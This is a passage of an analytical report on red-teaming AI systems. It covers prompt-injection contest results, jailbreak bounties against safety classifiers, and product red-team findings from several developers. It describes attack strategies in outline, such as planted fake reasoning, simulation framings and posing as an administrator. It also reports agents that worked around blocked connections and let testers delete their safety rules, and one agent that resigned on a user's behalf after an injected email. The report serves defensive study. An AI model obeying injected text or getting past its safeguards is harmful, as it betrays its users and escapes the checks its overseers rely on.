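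The average success rate over all sessions was 12.7%. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, presumably because many sessions contained several attempts.

Zou and colleagues turned the results into the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge, then took up to five for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, 4,700 in all. They tested 19 models, including two that had not been in the challenge. With one attack per behaviour, they elicited 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, they elicited nearly all of them on most models. More capable models were not consistently safer.

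The benchmark quickly became outdated. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarises Anthropic's tests, reports that single attacks from it succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview only 0.1% of the time, and that the rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts. TechFeed reports that Anthropic has since replaced the benchmark because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. The low success rates partly reflect improved models, but the attacks were also a fixed list by then. Kurakin and colleagues' agent swarm found new injections that worked against models the old contest attacks rarely broke.

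### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large contest covered only indirect attacks, and an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, including email assistants, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 8,648 attacks succeeded.

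The extra condition matters because users normally see only an agent's final reply. If the email assistant sends a budget to a stranger and mentions this in its reply, the user can warn the company, but if it reports only that it has summarised the morning's email, the leak may go unnoticed for months.

Two judges checked each attack. A tool judge checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A prompt judge, a language model, then scored the agent's final turn against criteria for that scenario, such as whether the reply revealed the injection or misled the user. The prompt judge had no access to the injected text or the agent's private reasoning. An attack counted only if it passed every judge that applied.

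The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude and GPT models generally had the lowest rates. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to break, but across all 13 models the link between capability and resistance was weak and could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

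The rates would have been higher without the concealment condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the prompt judge, which gives its 8.5% rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions passed the prompt judge, so its 0.5% rate implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. The larger figures are the relevant ones for a company that would lose just as much from a theft it noticed.

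Success rates also varied with the kind of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used ordinary tools, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. The organisers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, and suspect that these looked more like the models' safety training material. If so, part of the difference comes from the design of the scenarios.

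For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts and did not level off. Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. The steady growth is good evidence that participants had not exhausted the attacks that work after three weeks. It does not show that they kept finding new weaknesses at a constant rate, because reusing a template in another scenario also counted as a success. Successes against several models sped up after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody found a template that worked and participants reused it.

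The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful one, planting text that looked like the agent's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's source partly from its style. The small lead suggests that the choice of strategy mattered less than how well a participant carried it out, although most attempts combined several strategies.

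### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model in this test, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5.

How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had already broken. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues saw the same tendency in the earlier challenge, and also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

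The organisers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses that most models share. A simpler explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others and some models are harder to break, so an attack that breaks the hardest model will usually break the rest, while one that barely breaks the easiest model will fail elsewhere. The transfer results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a developer should worry about an attack that breaks a competitor's stronger model.

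Only 44 of the replayed attacks had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5, so the range of 44% to 81% is imprecise. Replays are also unreliable because attacks often failed the second time, even on the model they had originally broken, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model. Most of the replayed attacks had originally targeted weaker models, which helps to explain the 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

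Some attacks also carried over to other tasks. The organisers looked for groups of almost identical attacks that had worked in several scenarios. The largest, with 63 attacks, worked on 9 models and 21 of the 41 behaviours. These attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the agent would treat the attacker's text as system commands. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar pattern among 1,433 winning attacks from another contest. An attack that got a fake manager's approval past an expenses agent used the same form of persuasion as one that inflated an order from an industrial supplier.

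A company that successfully attacks its customer-service agent in a test may therefore learn something about its purchasing agent too, even without testing it. Failed attacks are less informative because the two agents have different tools and permissions.

### Results since the arena

Gray Swan planned to repeat the arena every quarter with new scenarios and models. The main results since then come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It is unclear whether the attacks come from the first arena or a later round.

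Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from July 2026. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The success rates for other developers' models were 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest GPT-5.6 version.

These differences are large, but Anthropic reported them about its own model, on a benchmark it had helped to develop. Anthropic had also proposed the original arena, whose organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models to train defences, but held back some data to keep later tests fair. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence of progress against attacks of this kind. It is weaker evidence about attacks designed specifically for Claude Opus 5, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed.

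### What the arena's rates leave out

Participants in the arena attacked some models more than others, with 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.1 was added partway through. The organisers found no clear link between the attack success rate on a model and the number of people who attacked it, and the ranking of models stayed fairly stable during the contest. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), for example, could reflect who attacked which model.

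A few skilled people also had a large effect on the results. Each of the four most widely successful templates came from a single participant. If the person behind the simulation template had not taken part, several models might have looked safer. Rerunning the contest with 464 other people would probably produce different templates, and no calculation based on the number of attempts can account for this.

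Attackers in the arena had an advantage over most real ones because they could see the whole conversation and knew which action the agent had to take. The organisers therefore describe the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are to a single injection. This claim is too strong because the rates include every failed draft. A skilled attacker's finished injection could succeed far more often, even with less information.

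Other conditions also helped the attackers. The organisers asked developers to switch off the filters normally used with some of the models, so the success rates are for the models alone, not finished products. Most models also ran without reasoning, so they did not work through the problem before acting. In the replays, attacks succeeded 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. In the earlier challenge, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant and made little difference to o3-mini. Reasoning probably makes models somewhat more resistant, but two small improvements are too little evidence to adjust the rates of the other models.

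Attacks were harder because each injection had a single chance to work. An attacker could not gain the agent's trust with one harmless document and exploit it with the next. Many real agents keep a memory or read several messages from the same person, and the arena's rates do not measure attacks that build up over time.

### Persistent attackers

The success rate per attempt, even if measured perfectly, does not give the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. The table compares the two kinds of figure.

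| Test | Success per attempt | Success with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | Under 1% over all levels | 17% of teams stole the forecast from GPT-4o-mini with all defences on |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Participants achieved 13 of 37 harmful goals |
| Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 |
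| Anthropic's July 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% with 15 attempts |
| Anthropic's July 2026 results, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 attempts |

The third row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have been 99%, so some goals were evidently much harder than others, as with CAISI's five malicious tasks.

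In the arena, too, some goals were much easier to achieve than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 324 attempts for each of the 37 harmful goals in the final results. If participants had spread their effort evenly and every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have achieved about 80% of the goals, but they achieved 35%. An attacker who doesn't care what harm the agent does can choose an easy goal and has a much better chance than the average suggests, but one who needs a particular document may fail however often they try.

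A persistent attacker also learns, which a fixed benchmark cannot capture. In LLMail-Inject, teams that beat the language-model detector needed an average of 506 attempts, and the number varied enormously between teams. Once a team had a working email, it could often adapt it to other levels. For a criminal who can send a working attack to a thousand mailboxes, the earlier failures no longer matter.

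Attackers in public challenges don't always succeed. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) describes an informal challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and tried to extract a secret. The assistant was instructed never to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email. After about 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded, and Google had suspended the assistant's account for receiving too much email. If the attempts had been independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But many were probably variations on the same few ideas, and the result does not show how well the assistant would resist a single attacker who could practise on a copy of it.

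## Paid expert tests of output-safety filters

In the injection contests, a program could usually check whether an attack had worked. In a jailbreak test, the attacker is the user, and any harm comes later from what they do with the answer, so a judge has to decide whether the answer is useful enough to matter.

An answer can break the developer's rules and still be vague, wrong or no better than a textbook. Jailbreaks also tend to make models less competent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 hard science questions under two jailbreaks of a kind that had got past an older filter. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. A novice who received such answers could not easily tell which were right.

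The best-documented tests look for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across most forbidden requests in a domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a novice trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need reliable, detailed help with many separate steps, so one lucky answer would not be enough. They work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and their paper describes the filters the company has tested most publicly.

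### Filters trained from written rules

Matching known strings was enough to protect a chatbot's secrets but not to recognise weapons advice, so Anthropic trains classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. The chemical-weapons version forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The permitted categories help stop the classifiers from blocking chemistry in general.

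A model without safety training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Programs translate these examples, paraphrase them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

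The original system had two classifiers, both adapted from language models. The input classifier checked the user's request. The output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it, because users expect text to appear immediately. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

To train the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues label each complete answer y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is not. If p_t is the estimate after token t, training reduces the sum over all tokens of

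−[y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)],

along with a second term that preserves the classifier's general language ability. The formula penalises confident mistakes at every point in the answer. As training proceeds, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one high estimate ends the answer and later text cannot reverse the decision.

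### The bounty

To test these classifiers, Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne, which organises payments to outsiders who report security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants knew the system's architecture and had to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of the classifiers, answer ten forbidden questions using a single method. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the model answered.

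Sharma and colleagues collected answers to the same questions from a model without safeguards. A language model turned these into a list of key points for each question, and another graded each submission by how many of those points it contained. A submission passed if it scored at least half as much as the average unguarded answer. For most of the programme, participants could find out which of their submissions had passed and resubmit once.

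None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

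One report seemed to pass everything, but Anthropic traced its success to a fault in the software around the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not count this against the classifiers themselves, though a real attacker would still have benefited from the fault.

The judge also had weaknesses. Very long answers could earn points through sheer volume, and Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicated. They conclude that the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers.

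They also replayed a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against different versions of the system. The model with ordinary safety training gave answers that passed the half-detail standard 14% of the time. The rate fell to 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. A model with no safety training reached only 16%, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that many answers no longer contained the forbidden information.

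Willison was disappointed that the bounty aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The results partly support him: more than 30 reports contained successful jailbreaks for the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest.

Sharma and colleagues defend their focus on universal jailbreaks with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the project needed detailed answers at ten steps, and the steps were independent and equally hard, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Under the same model, an attacker who already knew nine of the steps would need only one answer and would have a 60% chance of getting it.

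The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the bounty tested a filter that blocked too many ordinary requests for a commercial product.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone. In a static test, these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which could be due to chance, and increased computation by 23.7%. A filter built with the same method for the bounty's broader set of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

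From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Since 339 is also the number who passed the first question, it presumably excludes people who tried and failed to pass it.

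Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic classed one of their methods as a universal jailbreak and another as borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a working product it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the classifiers. The grader sometimes refused to grade an answer, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it properly would have changed only 0.26% of the results.

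The challenge and the bounty used different questions, rules and filters, so comparing their results does not show how much strength Anthropic gave up to make the filter practical. The challenge does show that participants could find a universal jailbreak with about as much effort as the bounty involved.

### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed more weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. Some answers look harmless unless read with the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the pair.

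An inexpensive first stage was added to save money. It screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, so a false alarm at this stage uses a little more computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations, which the model has to compute anyway. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

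The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that passed at least six of eight questions at the half-detail standard, and a universal one passed all eight.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost of filter (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
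| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. Anthropic estimates that this version adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which it takes to have raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. But the 0.38 figure came from a small sample, and Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The 0.05% rate is about a third lower than that.

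The evidence that the final version is harder to break is even weaker, because it rests on so few jailbreaks. If the final version had been as easy to break as the old pair, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries. Assuming independent queries, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one.

Anthropic also changed the bounty's terms for the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their grading lists. It also paid less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

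In 569,000 queries, bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Expert hours as a measure

Even if skilled people eventually break most filters, testers can measure how long it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because a publicly known method worked. The second required a new method and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

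The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks produced forbidden information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one.

Progress has also been uneven. Experts often needed much less time to jailbreak the same model on other forbidden subjects than on biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are especially hard to protect because users can disable the filters and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

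The hours reported in these tests measure different things. The institute's 7 hours is the time one successful expert needed. Cunningham and colleagues report the same kind of figure for individual finders, with an average of 27 hours for the four universal jailbreaks of the old pair and 100 hours for the one that beat the exchange classifier. The 1,736 hours for the final version is the total for all participants, including those who made no progress, so dividing it by 7 would not show how much stronger one filter is than the other.

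The reported hours also cover only the very few people who found jailbreaks and leave out everyone who gave up. The 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak, and the one high-risk jailbreak of the final version took 30 hours.

### Results from 2026

In 2026, safeguard testers have focused more on cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including requests in which the model acted as an agent over several turns.

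OpenAI strengthened the filters for its next model, GPT-5.6, and then strengthened the trained refusals of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives separate results for biology. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice the earlier model's 1.1%.

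The system card's jailbreak tests use the model without its production filters, so they measure only one layer of the defence. One test uses fixed prompts that attacking models wrote to beat earlier OpenAI models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for Astra's high score. OpenAI also ran adaptive attacks over several turns and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. None of these tests measures how many hours an expert would need to break the complete product.

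Anthropic has tried to make false alarms less disruptive. When the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, Anthropic has a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. A mistaken flag therefore need not end in a refusal, though the user may get a worse answer.

False alarms can be far more common in specialised work than in general traffic. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that the share of cases in one benchmark that triggered Anthropic's safety classifiers fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in measured robustness. The lower figure is still 100 times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their weapons filter across ordinary traffic. The two filters cover different subjects, but a refusal rate averaged over all users is a poor guide to how much a filter hinders a chemist or a security researcher.

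### What raising the cost achieves

The number of testing hours reported for a filter depends partly on who tested it, as the experts who broke the two-stage system showed. It also depends on what the testers knew and when the test ended. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and grading lists led to better submissions, so a test without them could make the same filter look stronger. If Anthropic had ended the February challenge after five days, it would have reported that nobody passed all eight questions.

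The most serious objection is that only the first attacker has to develop the jailbreak. In the institute's 10-minute result, the method was already public, so the expert only had to find it and apply it. A developer that hosts its own model can update the filter in response, and OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. But a developer can only fix a jailbreak it knows about, and someone who plans to use one has no reason to report it.

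Making jailbreaks harder and slower can still prevent harm. Many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or patience to spend days on a jailbreak. OpenAI argues that an attacker seeking biological weapons would probably need repeated, tailored help, so one bad answer is not its main concern. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to make that help hard to get.

A long search also gives the developer more chances to notice it. Even against the old pair of classifiers, testers found only one high-risk jailbreak per 53,000 queries or so. Someone searching this way through an ordinary account would probably leave a long record of blocked requests. In a risk report, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside its classifiers. Expert hours measured on the filter alone don't reflect any protection these other defences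 add.

This argument is weaker when the attacker is a skilled, well-funded group, for which 7 hours is one day's work. It is also weaker for cyberattacks because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a user can combine individually permitted steps from different sessions and accounts into a harmful operation.

The AI Security Institute makes the more limited claim that safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn about a dangerous capability and when malicious users can use it cheaply. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. However, the cost of building a model with any given capability keeps falling, and in late 2025 the institute estimated that open-weight models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, even an excellent filter on a hosted model may delay access to a new capability by less than a year.

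## Developers' and security teams' tests of working products

A working product has user accounts, stored passwords, network connections and a good deal of ordinary software around its model and filters. A fault in any of these can let an attacker in, even if the model resists every injection. Testers have to attack the whole product to find such faults, much as a penetration tester attacks a website.

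### Four recurring faults

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's AI Red Team on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When the team could exploit an agent, it usually found the same four faults, whatever software the agent was built on.

The most common problem was weak access control. Several agents held the credentials of individual employees but answered anyone on the company's internal network. If the email assistant worked this way, someone in another department could ask it for the confidential budget. Training the model to resist injected emails would not help, because the request would arrive through the same channel as the user's own requests. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and giving it only the permissions of the person using it.

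Many agents could also run code. Developers like to give an agent a command line because it handles many tasks without a separate tool for each. They try to make it safe with a list of permitted commands or a second model that reviews each command. But a coding agent has to run tests and install packages, and both actions execute whatever code the tests or packages contain. These commands look routine, so the reviewing model approves them. Removing the command line may not be enough either, because an agent that can write files may be able to change a settings file that another program later runs.

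Such a break-in is much more useful to attackers when the network allows unrestricted outgoing connections (open egress). Once their code is running inside an agent's environment, they can connect it directly to their own computer and stop working through the model. Where the network blocked outgoing connections by default, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through prompts to the agent. They had to keep it following their instructions, get past output filters and start again when it began to refuse, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

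The last fault was that agents could read passwords and access tokens in plain text. Developers often keep these secrets in a running program's settings so that they never reach the disk. This is reasonable when only the developer's code runs there, but an agent that can execute commands can print the settings. Even when an agent had no direct outbound connection, the testers could often lead it in small steps to show its secrets in the chat. NVIDIA advises keeping secrets in a separate service and giving the agent short-lived tokens that work for one task.

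Testing the model alone cannot find any of these faults, because they come from how the model was deployed. The protection NVIDIA's team saw most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. Testers regularly got past it by claiming to be administrators or debugging the system. Like David C, NVIDIA therefore wants ordinary code outside the model to enforce the limits. NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how many had each fault, so its account is more useful as a list of faults to check for than as evidence of how common they are.

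Another security team describes a similar result on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by professional firms. The team tested a consumer assistant using only the chat box that any customer has, and gained full control of the cloud computer it ran on. The assistant's developer had told it to be resourceful, and when a restriction blocked an outside connection, it tried one service after another until one worked. Its safety rules were in a text file that it could edit, so the testers removed them. They then had it write an email with a hidden injection designed to hijack another user's agent.

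The team sells such tests, and outsiders cannot check its account because it does not name the product. The account does suggest that persistence, a trait customers want, can leave an attacker with less to do.

### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* advises testers to begin with the harm a product could cause and work backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. Testers who begin with a favourite attack may spend their time on failures that do not matter in that product. The same model can help write fiction or summarise patient records, and a mistake in a patient summary is much more serious.

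In one operation, the team examined an application that used AI to process videos and relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file that made the server request material from inside Microsoft's network. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment. The flaw was an old and well-known type, and exploiting it involved no jailbreak or injection.

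Other researchers found a flaw in how GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot sent their answers. The answers were encrypted, but an eavesdropper could infer the length of each token and from that reconstruct much of the text. The leak was in the transmission, so improving the model could not have fixed it.

Some attacks combine weaknesses in the model and the software. In another operation, the red team used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of a product's internal functions. It then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Someone testing only the model might have recorded the first step as a minor leak of technical details.

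One model that accepted images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. A developer who adds image uploads to a chatbot therefore needs to repeat the jailbreak tests. Some other tests can be skipped, such as hiding instructions in an encoded message when the model is too small to decode it.

Microsoft's testers also act as ordinary users, including people in distress, because a product can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. The red team reports the failures, and the product's developers fix them. The testers then have to test the product again, since a fix can introduce new faults. Microsoft repeated this cycle for its Phi-3 models until they withstood a wide range of attacks.

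### Continuous testing of Gemini

Repeating the cycle by hand is slow when a developer releases new models every few months. Google DeepMind's team found its first successful injections manually, but could not keep up with model development that way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team automated the cycle.

In a typical test, a user mentions a passport number in a conversation with Gemini and later asks it to summarise the latest email. The email contains an injection designed to make Gemini send the number to the attacker. Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 conversations for each scenario, each with a different private value, and kept some for the final test.

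The attacker does not know what the real user has said, so one injected text has to work in many conversations. If x is the text and there are N practice conversations, the attacker tries to minimise

L(x) = (1/N) Σ F_i(x),

where F_i(x) is 1 if the attack fails in conversation i and 0 if it succeeds. L(x) is therefore the share of practice conversations in which the attack fails. An attack succeeds only if Gemini actually calls the email tool with the attacker's address and the correct private value.

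Shi and colleagues gave two of their attack programs, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, the probability that Gemini would make the desired call, so the programs could measure whether a change had helped even when the attack failed. The third, TAP, received only Gemini's output and counted how many edits would turn it into the desired call. If Gemini called the email tool but left out the passport number, the attempt scored better than one that produced an ordinary summary. The team had first tried a language model as the judge, which works for jailbreaks, but the model had trouble ranking near misses.

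In every scenario, at least one program found a text that worked against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences in over 70% of test conversations. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

The team turned these attacks into training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. It generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information.
2. It inserted successful injections. The search programs found a small number, and a language model rewrote them into thousands.
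3. It produced a good response to each one. To do this, it added a warning after the injected text telling Gemini not to reveal private information. A classifier then discarded any response that still followed the attacker.

Gemini 2.5 was trained on the conversations and the good responses. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so that the calendar results would show whether the protection extended to unfamiliar tools. The table gives the success rate of the best injected text each program found.

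| Attack program and tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, but much of the drop came from Beam Search, which adds random-looking tokens to a request. Attacks written in ordinary language did better, and TAP still nearly always succeeded with the calendar tool.

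On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive attacks they would have overestimated the new model's resistance.

Shi and colleagues then added the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt, and TAP's success rate with the calendar tool fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP had succeeded only 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning. But the warning also tells the assistant not to share private information even when the user wants it shared. Shi and colleagues suspect that it works well in their test because the attack is simple, needing only one extra tool call, and that it would do worse against longer attacks. Nasr and colleagues later defeated other prompting defences with a stronger search, which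 is another reason to doubt that the success rate would stay at 6.2%.

The tests had other limitations. The team used the same attack programs to train and evaluate Gemini, so the results are weak evidence of how it would fare against a different method. The attacks were mostly text. They also targeted the model without the additional protections in Google's products, so the table does not show how often attacks on Gemini's users would succeed.

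### The trained attacker for Atlas

OpenAI tests its Atlas browser in a similar way. The browser has an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types for the user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to hijack this agent.

The attacking model writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the Atlas agent would behave if it read the text. The simulator returns a record of the agent's actions and private reasoning, which can show, for example, where the agent began treating the text as suspicious. The attacking model revises the injection and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.

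OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attacks that work. The company chose this method because a harmful task such as a bank transfer can take many steps, and the attacker may not learn until the end whether it has succeeded. Some of the attacks it found steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI also says the attacks included strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

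In one example, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI uses such findings to train new versions of the agent, focusing on attacks that still succeed. It had released one retrained version to all Atlas users by the time it published the account in December 2025. Engineers also study the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other protections. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can add that technique to this process.

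The attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. This should help the company find some weaknesses before outsiders do. But the account gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much safer it made Atlas. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Some of the protection still depends on the user's attention, since OpenAI advises people to use the agent logged out where possible, give it narrow tasks and check its requests for confirmation.

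### Injection results in system cards

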